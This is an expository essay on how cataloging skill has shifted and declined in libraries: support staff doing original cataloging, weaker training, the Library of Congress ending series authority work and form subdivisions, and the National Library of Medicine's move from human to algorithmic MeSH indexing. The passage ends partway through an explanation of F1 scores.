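Support staff took on description much sooner than subject analysis. Mohr and Schuneman explain that the rules for subjects and for classifying nonfiction are less detailed than those for description, so catalogers have to apply them more creatively. A beginner with written instructions can transcribe the title page of *The Brethren in Moravia* but can't use them to work out that the book is about Hutterites.

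Most of the heads had more than one reason for the change. The most common, given by 39 of the 62 who responded, was that original cataloging helped support staff develop their careers. Mohr and Schuneman had expected cost to be the most common reason. Cost and the volume of work were nearly as common. A few libraries had a policy that professional librarians should not catalog at all.

Some of the heads said that original cataloging had improved their support staff's understanding of cataloging issues and even their copy cataloging. Another complained that people who switched between the two kinds of work checked so much of each copied record as to "defeat the purpose of copy cataloging." Both comments suggest that people who have had to fill in every field themselves look at more of the fields when they copy, but these are managers' impressions, and nobody tested the staff.

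Senior catalogers sometimes kept checking support staff's work after training ended. The disadvantage heads mentioned most often was the time spent training and supervising support staff and continuing to check their original work. One head pointed out that a title could take more total hours this way, although some of those hours were cheaper. High turnover made the problem worse because the library had to start training again with each new person.

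Buttlar and Garcha, in *Catalogers in Academic Libraries* (1998), looked at the change from the professionals' side. They sent a questionnaire to 500 American Library Association members who worked in cataloging and related jobs, and 271 returned it. Three-quarters of the respondents saw a trend toward giving support staff higher levels of cataloging. The researchers also asked which tasks the respondents did in 1997 and which they had done in 1987:

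| Task | 1987 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning subject headings | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| Copy cataloging | 71.6% | 68.2% |
| Editing problem records | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Training copy catalogers | 46.2% | 55.5% |
| Supervising support staff | 66.5% | 78.1% |
| Cataloging audiovisual materials | 49.1% | 66.7% |
| Cataloging digital documents | 4.7% | 44.3% |

The survey did not record how much time professionals spent on each task, so a manager who assigned one heading a month counted the same as a cataloger who assigned fifty a day. Professionals may therefore have done less of their old work as they took on new duties, even though they appeared to have given none of it up. Age may also explain part of the growth in supervision. About 170 people answered for 1987 and about 264 for 1997, and anyone who answered for both years had ten more years of seniority in 1997. Many of them would probably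 have become supervisors even if their libraries had not changed.

Other evidence suggests that professionals were cataloging less. The heads surveyed by Leysen and Boydston in 2003 reported a shift toward management and away from direct cataloging. Mohr and Schuneman, drawing on their own experience as catalogers, wrote that support staff in many academic libraries may spend much more of their time cataloging than professionals do. The professional who writes the rules and reviews other people's records may therefore have done less cataloging lately than anyone else in the department. Bainbridge feared something similar for plant operators, but in a library someone nearby still does the work by hand.

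The loss of 302 professionals therefore probably overstates the loss of skill. Some of the skill moved to people who rarely appear in library statistics. The label "copy cataloging" can also hide skilled work. One library told the Association of Research Libraries that staff without faculty rank handled all of its copied records, including adding subject headings and doing some of the classification, which required them to decide what books were about.

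### How a beginner learns to catalog

A professional cataloger traditionally took a course in library school, began work on simple books, had a senior colleague correct every record, and eventually earned the right to add records without review.

Library schools have cut back the cataloging training that starts this sequence. Leysen and Boydston quote one account that by the mid-1980s most schools offered at most two cataloging courses, and that the first was often a kind of "cataloging appreciation course." They also cite Joudrey's study of 48 schools in the early 2000s, in which 43.8% of the programs required a basic cataloging course. Vellucci had found 63% in a similar study in 1997. Many schools had replaced the requirement with a general introduction to organizing information.

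These percentages describe what every student had to learn, including future children's librarians and archivists. Students who wanted to become catalogers could still take cataloging courses where their school offered them. The more important loss may be among people who became catalogers without having planned to and had never taken a cataloging course.

Employers noticed the change, and in 2001 the Program for Cooperative Cataloging's *White Paper on PCC Role in Continuing Education for Catalogers* reported that many schools no longer covered the basics of the cataloging rules, authority control, subject analysis and classification. The PCC, whose members contribute records made to common standards, was making a case for its own training, so it had a reason to stress the gap. But it also acknowledged that even excellent courses did not prepare people for a cataloger's daily work, so restoring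 the old courses would have solved only part of the problem.

Support staff often start without having taken a cataloging course. *Paraprofessional Catalogers in ARL Libraries*, a survey of the minimum education and experience libraries required, found no single model of training. Libraries expected less education from copy catalogers than from original catalogers, and trained staff on the job.

On the job, beginners learn mostly from revision, in which a senior cataloger compares a new record with the book line by line and returns it with corrections. Suppose a beginner catalogs *The Brethren in Moravia* without a record to copy and chooses the heading "Moravian Church." The reviser asks what in the book supports that choice. The beginner reads the introduction, finds that the book is about Hutterites, and learns to distrust a heading that merely resembles the title. A beginner who only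 edits copied records gets less of this practice.

Revision can also test whether someone is ready to work alone. The Massachusetts/Five College Funnel's *New members & trainings* describes how this works for authority records in a group of libraries that contribute them jointly. New contributors attend live online classes twice a week for five weeks. They can then create records, but the group's coordinator reviews their work until they become independent. Anyone who never does stays under review "in perpetuity." This is a good rule because finishing a course does not automatically entitle anyone to work unchecked, though the arrangement depends heavily on the coordinator.

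Experts train the beginners, so a department that loses most of its experts recovers slowly. For example, a department might have four experts, each of whom can train one person at a time, with training taking two years. If three of them retire together and the library immediately hires replacements, the remaining expert can train one replacement in the first two years. Those two experts can then train the other two, so the department has four experts again after four years. If the last expert also leaves before training anyone, the department can't recover without outside help. An annual headcount would still show that departure as a smaller loss than the first three.

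Mentoring and written instructions can each save part of what a retiring expert knows. In 2014 the Library of Congress union hoped that a new federal program would let retiring employees work part time and mentor their colleagues. But Leysen and Boydston report that Akins, a librarian in Texas, advised against having new staff shadow the person about to retire, because the method relies too heavily on that person, and recommended good documentation instead. Documentation works well for local procedures, but a list of correct headings would not teach a beginner to notice the problem with *The Brethren in Moravia*. The beginner needs practice and someone who can correct it.

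The simplest books would make the best practice material, but they often already have a shared record. Copying these records had taken many such books away from beginners long before language models could draft new records. A library can still set some aside for training. Gelber and Kandarasheva's *PCC Training for Copy Catalogers* describes how Columbia University Libraries trained copy catalogers, under supervision, to create full-standard records for works of literature. The trainees worked in several languages and scripts, establishing the authors' names and proposing classification numbers for them. Gelber and Kandarasheva report faster processing and high-quality records.

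The program shows that copy catalogers can learn skilled original work under supervision. Literature is a sensible place to begin because libraries often classify a novel by its author and can say little about its topic. But this also means that literature gives catalogers less practice in deciding what a history book, for example, is about. Mohr and Schuneman found a similar pattern in that support staff classified literature in 53 libraries but nonfiction in only 42.

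In Leysen and Boydston's survey, 42% of respondents had library-school students or interns doing cataloging. This gives future catalogers some practice, as long as someone at the library has time to revise their work.

### Did the profession adapt?

Many librarians would disagree that cataloging declined. Libraries that share records need fewer people to write them, and the remaining catalogers can spend their time on harder material. On this view, the number of experts matters only relative to the amount of work that needs them.

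Good evidence supports part of this argument. Howley surveyed 29 mid-sized academic libraries in the United States and Canada in 1989 and again in 2003. Sixteen of their cataloging departments had lost staff, a few as much as half. Eight of the sixteen nevertheless cataloged more titles a year, and four kept up their old rate. In *Cataloging Staff Costs Revisited*, Morris, Hobert and colleagues (2000) used a time and cost study that began at Iowa State University in 1987 to show that cataloging had become cheaper. They attributed the savings largely to shared records and believed that quality had improved.

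Howley's comparison may be too favorable. Eight of the 37 libraries she reached in 1989 did not send full answers in 2003. Four of the eight sent partial answers, mainly because they were in the middle of a major reorganization. The libraries also counted their output in different ways. More importantly, a count of titles doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. A department that doubles its output by accepting records unread will have the same statistics as one whose catalogers became twice as efficient.

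Job advertisements support the claim that the remaining work demands more skill. In the studies that Leysen and Boydston review, employers in the 1990s asked most often for knowledge of cataloging tools and automated systems. By 2002 they were also advertising for specialists in electronic resources and metadata, the descriptive information attached to digital files. But a library may advertise for more skill than the job requires or than the person it hires has. Newer skills, such as describing websites, also don't replace the ability to read a language such as Armenian.

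Some of Buttlar and Garcha's respondents thought quality had already suffered. One blamed support staff, who had "less education and less intellectual ability." Another thought many librarians were obsessive about cataloging, and that their double and triple checking created backlogs that would lead libraries to outsource the work. This cataloger's department was highly productive because it concentrated on the parts of a record that affect searching. That is a reasonable policy if the department can tell which errors matter to readers.

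### The skills that managers miss

Managers complain more about gaps in particular kinds of knowledge, most clearly languages, than about cataloging skill in general. Some of the heads in Mohr and Schuneman's survey said that their support staff lacked the foreign-language or subject knowledge for original cataloging. Others praised their staff's language skills, and about a third of the libraries in Leysen and Boydston's survey had hired support staff specifically for their knowledge of a language or subject. A library without such staff can send the books to a contractor. About 11% of Buttlar and Garcha's respondents said their libraries outsourced foreign-language cataloging. Outsourcing gets the books into the catalog, but as Jansen found in Stockton, it doesn't give the library anyone who can check the contractor's work.

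The ability to write original records is also at risk in small departments. Almost a third of Buttlar and Garcha's respondents worked in libraries with only one professional cataloger. If support staff there do not write original records, the library loses that ability when the cataloger resigns. A survey that recorded only whether the library did original cataloging would not show this risk before the cataloger left.

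The evidence on authority control is mixed. In 2000 the Program for Cooperative Cataloging surveyed catalogers about the training they needed and received about 80 replies. A task group instructed to recommend training sessions on authority control then produced the program's *Final Report/Recommendations*. Yet the share of Buttlar and Garcha's respondents who did authority work had risen from 76.9% in 1987 to 83.7% in 1997. Catalogers may have been doing the work while feeling unprepared for it or short of time, but the surveys don't establish either.

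Available training can leave out local knowledge. LIANZA's *New Zealand Based Cataloguing Paper Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that New Zealand librarians who had taken courses overseas saw the lack of teaching on Ngā Upoko Tukutuku, the Māori subject headings, as an obvious gap. A graduate of such a course could catalog very well by international standards and still be unable to tell whether a Māori heading was right.

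Newcomers continue to look for help. *Cataloging Services Updates* (George, January 2026) reported strong demand for both basic and advanced cataloging instruction among members of RAILS, an Illinois library system. RAILS's *iCAMP* pairs less experienced catalogers with mentors for nine months. Colorado Virtual Library's *A Learning Cohort for Beginning and “Accidental” Library Catalogers* offers free group study and monthly discussions of members' own cataloging problems, without graded homework. These programs can keep an isolated cataloger from giving up. But neither replaces a reviser who finds the errors a beginner missed, because a mentor who meets a beginner once a month sees few of the beginner's records, and a discussion group can help only with problems its members have noticed.

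The *PCC Survey on Training and Mentorship Needs* (2025), from the Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC), invited catalogers to describe their experiences and interests, whether or not they had taken part in PCC programs. A task group completed its final report on training and mentorship in January 2026, according to the PCC's page at the Library of Congress. A survey like this can identify the training catalogers want, but it can't identify the errors they would miss.

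Some libraries may be able to fill the gaps by sharing people as well as records. The *Concept Note* from the Center for Research Libraries (CRL) proposes a network through which libraries would coordinate their cataloging, starting with a small pilot. If gaps remained, CRL might do the cataloging itself or hire contractors. To join, libraries would need a common way to state what cataloging they need and what they can do for others. Writing this statement could also show a department which languages only one person on its staff can catalog.

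## Which institutions keep up quality, and what happens when one steps back

A library that copies records also relies on other people to write the rules and maintain the lists of names and subjects that the records use. For American libraries, most of this work falls to three bodies. The Library of Congress maintains the subject headings and writes much of the guidance on using them, OCLC runs WorldCat, and the Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) coordinates the libraries that contribute records meeting common standards. If one body drops a task, other libraries have to take it up or do without. In 2006 the Library of Congress stopped controlling the titles of series, and there is some evidence of how well other libraries took over this work.

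### What local libraries leave to others

In the mid-2000s, Oregon State University's library could find a full shared record, with a call number and subject headings, for about 85% of the books it bought. Sapon-White, its head of cataloging, explains in *Series Authority Control at Oregon State University* that a junior member of staff downloaded most copied records without checking their headings against the authority file. The library still had catalogers who could check the headings, but this was no longer part of the routine.

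No library could maintain the authority file alone. In the year to September 1996, catalogers at 203 libraries added more than 100,000 names to it, according to the Library of Congress's *NACO Libraries Contribute 100,000 Name Authority Records in FY 1996* (1996). New contributors need training and then a reviewer for their work. ALCTS reported in 2018 that two courses a year were producing about 50 new contributors, and that the program needed more reviewers.

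Subject headings depend on a smaller group. Other libraries can propose new headings, but one division of the Library of Congress processes the proposals. In August 2023 the Library temporarily capped each monthly list of subject headings at 200 proposals because the division had too much work. Once a list was full, the Library added only proposals needed for forthcoming books and held the rest for the next list. In April 2025 it paused routine work on the headings because the same division had to train staff to use a new computer system, though work on proposals for forthcoming books continued. Catalogers elsewhere who were able to write a heading for a new topic might still have had to wait.

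These delays had ordinary causes, but after the Librarian of Congress was dismissed in May 2025, librarians also worried about political ones. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign Library's *Dismissal of the Librarian of Congress and the Register of Copyrights* (2025) warned that the loss of leadership endangered programs that research libraries depend on.

### The work that the Library of Congress stopped

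A series is a group of separately titled books that also share a title, such as Jeffery Deaver's novels about Lincoln Rhyme. Publishers may word the shared title differently from one volume to the next, and unrelated series may have the same title, such as *Annual report*. A series authority record gives the agreed form of the title and specifies whether to shelve the volumes together. A cataloger who "traces" a series adds the agreed title to each book's record, so that readers can find all the volumes in one list. If the series is untraced, each record has only the wording printed on the book. A keyword search may still find the series if the reader guesses that wording and the library's software searches that part of the record.

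The Library of Congress considered giving up its work on series authorities in the early 1990s, but decided to continue after more than a year of analysis and wide consultation (Thomas, *LC Decision on Series Authorities -- Pt. 1*, 1994). The accompanying recommendations included mandatory refresher courses to maintain catalogers' skills (Thomas, *LC Decision on Series Authorities -- Pt. 2*, 1994).

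On April 20, 2006, the Library announced that from May 1 its catalogers would no longer create, update or even consult series authority records. According to the announcement, which Persing (2006) forwarded in *LC to stop creating series authority records*, almost a quarter of the Library's new book records in fiscal 2004 had series statements (82,447 of 344,362). Its catalogers made 8,770 new series authority records that year, and its PCC partners made 9,453. The Library argued that keyword searching had improved enough to give adequate access, and that the time saved outweighed the harm. It cited no study of how much work the change would create elsewhere.

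Many librarians were furious. Nearly 3,500 people signed a petition against the decision, Inside Higher Ed reported in 2006. Elaine Sanchez of Texas State University, who helped start the petition, said that most librarians relied on the Library's records "pretty much wholesale." The Library's own union asked it to reconsider, and the American Library Association submitted testimony to a congressional committee. Not every librarian sympathized. Free Range Librarian's blog post *a series of thoughts* (2006) summed up most of the complaints in three points: the work is important, the Library is supposed to do it for us, and nobody asked us first.

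The PCC declined to oppose the decision. In *PCC Statement on LC Series Authority Record Change*, Watson (2006) explained that every member could decide how much of its cataloging would follow PCC standards, and that the PCC would treat the Library of Congress like any other member. This was consistent with the PCC's rules, but the Library of Congress made nearly half of the new series records, more than any other member. Watson acknowledged that the change would have widespread effects.

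The protest delayed the decision by only a month, but the Library of Congress dropped the most destructive part of the plan, which was to remove the series access points from records it copied from other libraries. The final policy, described in the Library's *Frequently Asked Questions about Series*, left them in place. OCLC prevented the Library's plainer records from overwriting fuller ones in WorldCat and let all libraries edit the series information in the Library's records.

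The Library now left the access points in place without checking them. It therefore changed the definition of "lccopycat," a code it puts on some copied records, to warn that the series might not have been checked against the authority file. A cataloger who knew only the old definition would have trusted these records too much.

### Who took over the series work

To replace everything the Library of Congress had been doing, its partners would have needed to almost double their output. The table shows how many new series authority records they made in each fiscal year, which ends in September.

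| Fiscal year | New series records by PCC partners |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 9,453 |
| 2006 | 9,865 |
| 2007 | 10,465 |
| 2008 | 12,536 |
| 2012 | 12,585 |
| 2013 | 9,323 |

The 2004 figure is from the Library's announcement. The next two are from its *Program for Cooperative Cataloging Statistics* for fiscal 2007, and the rest are from the 2008 and 2013 editions. By 2008 the partners were making about 3,100 more series records a year than in 2004. This replaced roughly a third of what the Library had contributed, so the combined total fell from 18,223 to 12,536. In 2013 the partners made fewer series records than they had before the Library stopped. They may not have been abandoning series in particular, because their new book records also fell by 24% that year.

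These totals don't show how many of the missing records anyone needed. Sapon-White's study at Oregon State gives a better indication. Between June 2006 and December 2007, the library added 53,911 records to its catalog, of which 977, or about 2%, had an untraced series. Only 60 of these were records that the Library of Congress had made after its decision. Staff periodically listed the records with an untraced series, looked up each title in the authority file and corrected the record where necessary. This work took about two hours a month.

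Other libraries also told PCC members in 2007 that the effect was small. The University of Colorado at Boulder found 24 untraced series in 1,500 new records. Over three months, Duke attributed five manual corrections to the Library's decision. Northwestern used a program that compared series titles with the authority file, corrected what it could, and emailed a cataloger about the rest. Reviewing the emails took minutes a day.

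The predicted burden did not appear at these libraries, at least in the first year and a half, but all of them had catalogers who knew how to do the work. Sapon-White thought public libraries, which buy many children's series, might have more trouble. No comparable study followed a library without trained staff.

The figure of 60 may also be low because other libraries had already traced many of the series. Oregon State was buying about 15,000 books a year, and the Library of Congress had been putting series statements in almost a quarter of its book records. Sapon-White suspected that catalogers elsewhere had done much of the tracing before Oregon State downloaded the records, but the study could not test this. If he was right, Oregon State's two hours a month understate the time spent by libraries as a whole, since the first library to buy a book would have done most of the work.

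The Government Printing Office was the largest source of untraced series, with 625 of the 977 records. It had announced in June 2006 that it would not follow the Library of Congress and would continue its series work. Yet many of its records left a series untraced when the authority file called for tracing it. Sapon-White had no figures from before 2006, so the Printing Office may have been doing this all along.

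Libraries gradually stopped handling series the same way. In August 2008 the PCC made tracing optional for its members. Michigan State University stopped requiring it for numbered series in 2018, and according to MSUL's *Series tracing and authority records* (2018), practice now differs widely from library to library. A reader who finds a complete list of a series in one catalog can't assume another catalog will have one. In its *Policy for Series Treatment Decisions*, Valparaiso University still told its catalogers in 2018 to follow the Library of Congress's practice on series.

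The Library of Congress continued to train PCC members in series work and answer their questions after its own catalogers stopped doing that work. If Bainbridge's argument applies here, such training will probably get worse as the teachers who once did the job retire. Nobody seems to have tested whether this has happened.

### Speed or careful subject access

A month before the series decision, the Library of Congress published a report it had commissioned from Karen Calhoun, a librarian at Cornell. According to Inside Higher Ed, Calhoun argued that students and scholars routinely bypassed library catalogs and that the catalog's "processes and structures are unsustainable." She urged libraries to process records in batches, to accept as many as possible without review or changes, and to judge their service by how quickly readers got material rather than by how complete the records were. She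 also recommended dismantling the Library of Congress Subject Headings.

Thomas Mann, a reference librarian at the Library of Congress, replied in a paper for the Library's union. He thought Calhoun had drawn unjustified conclusions about the digital age and cared more about saving money than making libraries easier to use. He believed that a research library should promote scholarship instead of competing for market position, and that scholars would suffer if libraries gave up the headings that group books by subject.

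Even if Calhoun is right that most people search elsewhere, Mann could still be right that the remaining users need the headings. A historian of the Hutterites who relies on keywords will miss books that use different words. Readers looking for a known title lose little from a wrong heading and benefit from getting the book sooner.

Libraries that follow Calhoun's advice and accept copied records without review save staff time, but they also stop finding errors in those records. In the earlier calculation, the chance of inspection becomes zero, so an error survives however many libraries copy the record. A manager can measure how quickly a book reaches the shelf, but is unlikely to hear from the reader who never found *The Brethren in Moravia* because it was under the wrong heading.

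The Library of Congress responded to the series protest by setting up the Working Group on the Future of Bibliographic Control, with members from libraries, OCLC, Google and Microsoft. The group's report, *On the Record* (2008), concluded that the Library could not continue to perform all the roles it had assumed and that other institutions with the necessary expertise "must step forward." The group recommended recruiting more PCC members and giving libraries more incentive to share records, but it deliberately set no timetable and offered no plan for carrying out its recommendations.

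The Library endorsed these ideas. Marcum (2008) wrote in *Response to On the Record* that the Library was already loading 70,000 to 90,000 records a year from more than thirty booksellers, whose records followed the cataloging rules to varying degrees. Marcum, who ran the Library's library services, including cataloging, had asked Mann for comments and reported that he remained skeptical.

In *Entering an Alternate Universe*, Janet Swan Hill of the University of Colorado considered what the recommendations of *On the Record*, which she co-edited, would require of libraries. She pointed out that libraries everywhere had been cutting back. When her own library stopped keeping up with lists of new headings, hardly anyone outside it felt the effect, whereas any change at the Library of Congress affected everyone. She argued that libraries would have to rethink their obligations to each other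 and make more use of work by people outside libraries. This is reasonable advice, but somebody still has to do the work if every library plans to rely on others.

### Why each library waits for another

Each library has good reason to leave this work to someone else. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a cataloger takes 40 minutes to create an authority record for a new series, and that the record then saves 5 minutes at every library that buys the series. If a hundred libraries buy it, they save 500 minutes in total. But the library that makes the record spends 40 minutes and saves only 5, so it does better to wait for another library to make it, and if they all wait, none of them saves any time.

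For most of the twentieth century, the Library of Congress did much of this work for its own collections and shared the results. In 2006 it compared the costs and benefits of whether to continue, much as any other library would. The reasons it gave for stopping included the time its own catalogers would save, but not the time catalogers elsewhere would have to spend.

While the Library was still doing the work, other libraries had little reason to keep people who could do it. A manager who let the skill lapse saved money immediately and saw no drop in quality, because good records kept arriving. No one paid libraries to keep extra skilled staff in case the Library stopped. Many libraries could make the same cut without knowing about the others, and then all discover the shortage at the same time.

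The series case turned out fairly well partly because members of the Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) were already making just over half of the new series records, so many catalogers were in practice when the Library of Congress stopped making them. Some members also cared enough about series to do more than their share.

### Form subdivisions

In January 2025 the Library of Congress announced that it would stop adding form subdivisions, such as "Juvenile fiction," to its subject headings. It began leaving them out in February 2026. CCS's *Summary of “Report on the Elimination of Subfield V”* (2026) shows the effect on a children's comic, *Bad Kitty Gets a Phone*. The old record has five subject headings, including "Cats—Juvenile fiction" and "Cats—Comic books, strips, etc." The new one has three, starting with plain "Cats," and puts the form in separate terms such as "Graphic novels."

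The Library argues that this makes cataloging simpler. At a PCC meeting in February 2026, members noted that building headings correctly involves a "steep training onramp" for beginners. If experts are scarce, it makes sense to adopt rules that require less expertise. But readers then need a catalog that lets them search by topic and form together. Otherwise, a child looking for cat stories will have to pick them out from books on cat care.

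A working group of the American Library Association surveyed library workers about the change and received 699 responses (Shaw 2026, *Report of the ALA Core SAC Working Group on $v Retention*). Of those who answered the question, 71% opposed the change and 14% supported it, while 55% had not known it was coming. According to the group, 60% of public catalogs had no dedicated search for form or genre, and 42% had no way to filter results by form or genre.

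The survey also found that 67% of libraries lacked the time or knowledge to add the missing subdivisions to all the records that might need them. This is the closest thing here to a measure of how many libraries could replace a central service, but it is rough because it relies on self-assessment and combines lack of time with lack of knowledge. Hiring clerks to take over catalogers' other work could help a library recover if its catalogers were skilled but busy, but not if they had never learned the rules. The opposition figure is also less reliable than it looks, since people who disliked the change were probably more likely to answer.

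The Library said that no other institution had to follow its practice, but continuing alone becomes harder if the Library also changes the shared list. In July 2026, Jurgemeyer's *Proposals related to $v from Tentative List 2607* relayed the working group's objection to a plan to replace "Botany—Pre-Linnean works" with "Pre-Linnean botany." The old heading is for books written by botanists before Linnaeus, while the new one would presumably also cover modern books about them. The Library had already deleted the records with form subdivisions from its list of children's headings. The working group's *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress* (2026) reports that the Library had suggested it might do the same to the main list as soon as 2027.

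CCS, an Illinois library consortium, decided to keep the subdivisions for now and study the effects. It planned to spend June to October 2026 collecting data on how readers use headings, to monitor incoming records, and possibly to vote on the question in February or May 2027. This is better than a petition alone because the data could show whether readers miss the subdivisions that catalogers are trying to save. CCS also has to find out whether Backstage, the company that updates its headings, can adapt its process to the local practice.

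Vendors like Backstage can save a library a great deal of checking, but the library has to know when their rules don't suit it. IFLS's *Supplemental information* (2025), prepared for a committee of a Wisconsin library system, describes a record for one of Deaver's novels that went to Backstage with a link to the Lincoln Rhyme series and came back without it. Backstage had correctly followed the instruction in the national authority record to treat the phrase as a quotation, not a series. Backstage could change this setting, but the library first had to notice that the link was missing.

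### The end of the manuscripts program

The Library of Congress is also ending the National Union Catalog of Manuscript Collections (NUCMC), a free service it has run since 1959. The service cataloged letters, diaries and other papers for archives that could not do so themselves. By 2013 it had described about 130,000 collections in some 1,800 archives, according to *About the National Union Catalog of Manuscript Collections* by Goodman (2013), who was one of the service's two catalogers.

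An archive sent NUCMC basic facts about a collection, such as its dates, size and main subjects. A NUCMC cataloger turned them into a record, added it to WorldCat, and sent the archive a copy to correct. The Library of Congress's *Frequently Asked Questions* told archives that they didn't need to know anything about cataloging. Archives could recognize a wrong date or a misspelled family name, but they relied on NUCMC for the correct headings.

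In June 2026, a librarian asked whether the Library of Congress planned to fill the gaps that NUCMC would leave. Cooey (2026) replied in *Library of Congress Report to CC:DA June 2026* that the program was ending and therefore needed no staff. Its closure could be harder for other institutions to make up for than the series decision, even though it involves far fewer catalogers. NUCMC accepted only archives that could not catalog in WorldCat, so its users were the ones least able to take over the work. Some may have learned to catalog there since they joined, and others could hire contractors or work with a larger library nearby, but it is too early to know how many will.

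### Counting records instead of people

*On the Record* recommended that libraries develop better measures to guide their decisions. In 2013, five years later, the PCC's annual statistics still counted only records. They don't show how many catalogers could establish a new series title without help, or review a beginner's work. If the Library of Congress had asked its partners for those numbers before April 2006, it could have estimated how much of the work they could take over.

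## How medical indexing passed from people to an algorithm

The National Library of Medicine (NLM), a United States government library, indexes the articles in more than 5,000 medical journals. Its indexers used to read each article and choose terms for it from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed list that serves the same purpose as the Library of Congress headings for books. In 2002 NLM began using software to suggest terms to the indexers, and since April 2022 the software has assigned the terms for every journal. People review about a third of the results, so for most new articles nobody at NLM reads the text and decides what it is about.

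### More articles than people could index

An indexer typically gave an article 10 to 15 terms. Some named its topics, such as "Hip Fractures," and could carry a subheading such as "drug therapy." Others, called check tags, recorded who or what had been studied, such as "Humans," "Female" or "Aged." Publication types identified the kind of article, such as a clinical trial or review. The terms go into MEDLINE, NLM's database of indexed articles, which is free to search through the PubMed website. A search for the MeSH term "Myocardial Infarction" also finds articles that say only "heart attack." Such searches matter most to people preparing systematic reviews, who try to find every study on a question.

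The list of indexing terms grew from 4,300 in 1960 to 30,194 in 2022, with many rules about how to combine them (Krithara, Mork and colleagues, *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, 2023). The number of articles also grew, mainly because existing journals published more of them (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, *12 years on*, 2017). *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) reports that NLM added 734,052 articles to MEDLINE in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023, an increase of 74%. It also cites an estimate that indexing cost about $10 an article. At that price, indexing everything by hand would have cost about $7.3 million in 2013 and $12.8 million in 2023, while NLM's budget was flattening.

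By January 2021, 576,735 articles were waiting for indexing terms. Articles that people indexed in fiscal 2021 took 145 days on average. Searches that rely on these terms can't find an article until it has them, so a fair comparison with software has to count the delay as a disadvantage of human indexing, even if the terms are good.

### Suggestions for the indexers

NLM introduced the Medical Text Indexer (MTI) in 2002. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 publications about the software and explains that the first version had two main parts. One matched the words in an article's title and abstract to a large medical vocabulary and translated the matches into MeSH terms. The other found similar articles that people had already indexed and collected their MeSH terms. MTI combined and ranked the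 two sets of terms, and indexers could use or ignore the suggestions.

NLM made the early lists long so that indexers could pick what they needed. Between 2007 and 2010, only about 30% of the suggested terms matched the indexers' choices. Krithara and colleagues, who include an NLM developer of MTI, report that the mismatches slowed the indexers down. An indexer who saw an unexpected term had to go back to the article to check whether the software was wrong or the indexer had missed something. NLM shortened the lists, and the share of matching terms rose to about 50%.

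When the algorithm's suggestions were poor, indexers had to reread articles, which took time but may have helped them catch some omissions. They had less reason to reread as the suggestions improved. Indexers' use of the suggestions rose from about 16% in 2002 to 62% in 2014, according to Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman.

In a 2007 evaluation cited by Giustini and colleagues, less experienced indexers appeared to rely heavily on MTI. Some experienced indexers ignored its suggestions, while others used them only to make sure they hadn't missed a major topic. A beginner who starts from MTI's list gets less practice deciding what an article is about than an indexer who chooses terms before looking at it. But the evaluation doesn't show that beginners accepted more wrong terms or learned more slowly. Some may have learned the vocabulary faster by seeing good suggestions.

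### The software takes the beginner's place

By 2011 indexers had noticed that MTI did very well on a few journals. For 14 of them, NLM used MTI for the first round of indexing, and an experienced indexer then corrected and completed the work. Krithara and colleagues write that NLM treated the software like a novice indexer.

Indexers' feedback went into the software's rules. The senior indexer still practiced finding errors, but there was no beginner to learn from the corrections, as there would be in a cataloging department. This can't have mattered much at first, since the arrangement covered only 51 journals in 2015, about 1% of the total, and beginners had plenty of other articles to work on.

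NLM then reduced the human role in steps. It first automated the indexing of short articles that comment on other articles. Indexers had been copying the terms for these from the original article, much as catalogers copy records. In 2017 NLM began a trial in which indexers reviewed all the software's work on certain journals, but from only the title and abstract rather than the full text they normally used. This was a fair test of the software, which also used only the title and abstract. As a check on the finished indexing, however, it was like checking a catalog record without the book. If only the body of an article mentioned that the patients were over 80, the reviewer would not know that a check tag was missing.

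Full automation began in late 2019, when NLM used a version called MTIA (Medical Text Indexer-Auto) to index eight journals. NLM extended it to 40% of journals in 2021 and to all of them in April 2022. At first, people scanned every article that MTIA indexed. By December 2021 they were concentrating on selected groups, such as articles about genes and proteins, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021).

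MTIA searched the title and abstract for MeSH terms, their synonyms and other trigger phrases. It gave more weight to phrases that appeared often or in prominent places, then applied hundreds of rules that people had written over the years. For example, the word "patients" normally triggered the check tag "Humans," but a rule blocked this in veterinary journals. The software could also use a journal's history. Indexers had assigned "Cryopreservation" to 89% of recent articles in the journal *Cryobiology*, so the software could suggest it even when nothing in the abstract mentioned it. That suggestion would be wrong for articles like the other 11%.

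Indexing became much faster. NLM cleared the backlog, which had peaked at more than 850,000 articles, and new articles now usually receive their indexing terms within a day.

### Learning from past indexing

In April 2024 NLM replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network, which learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. NLM trained it on millions of MEDLINE articles published between 2007 and 2022. MTIX uses each article's title, abstract, journal and date to calculate which terms an indexer would probably have assigned. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) says the program can identify "complex fractures and dislocations of the hip" as being about hip fractures even though the words are out of order. It also doesn't assign "Elephants" to an article that mentions "the elephant in the room."

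MTIX assigns about 13 terms to an article, close to the number that people used to assign, while MTIA assigned seven or eight. MTIX still doesn't use the full text, because publishers' licenses generally don't let NLM process it by computer and many articles are too long for the model.

New terms are a bigger problem for MTIX than they were for MTIA. When NLM added a term to MeSH, it could put the term and its synonyms into MTIA's dictionary, and the existing rules would apply. MTIX instead needs many examples of articles that should and should not have the term. NLM's Alex Sticco (2024) told users in February 2024 that NLM could no longer supply enough examples because it had stopped indexing large numbers of articles by hand. For now, NLM would handle new terms by matching words, much as MTIA had done.

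NLM also planned for experienced curators, who review and correct machine-indexed records, to index small sets of articles by hand. These sets would be used to train the model on new terms and on old ones whose meaning had changed, and would include articles that seemed to need a term but didn't. To choose these examples, a curator must know the subject and the indexing rules well, and can't get the right answer from the model because it hasn't been trained on the term yet. The software still depends on this kind of work, but fewer people now practice it.

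### What an F1 score means

NLM tests its software by comparing the terms it assigns with those that people assigned to the same articles. Suppose a person assigns 12 terms to an article and the software assigns 10, of which 8 are the same. Precision is the share of the software's terms that match, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of the person's terms that the software found, 8 out of 12, or 67%. F1 combines the two:

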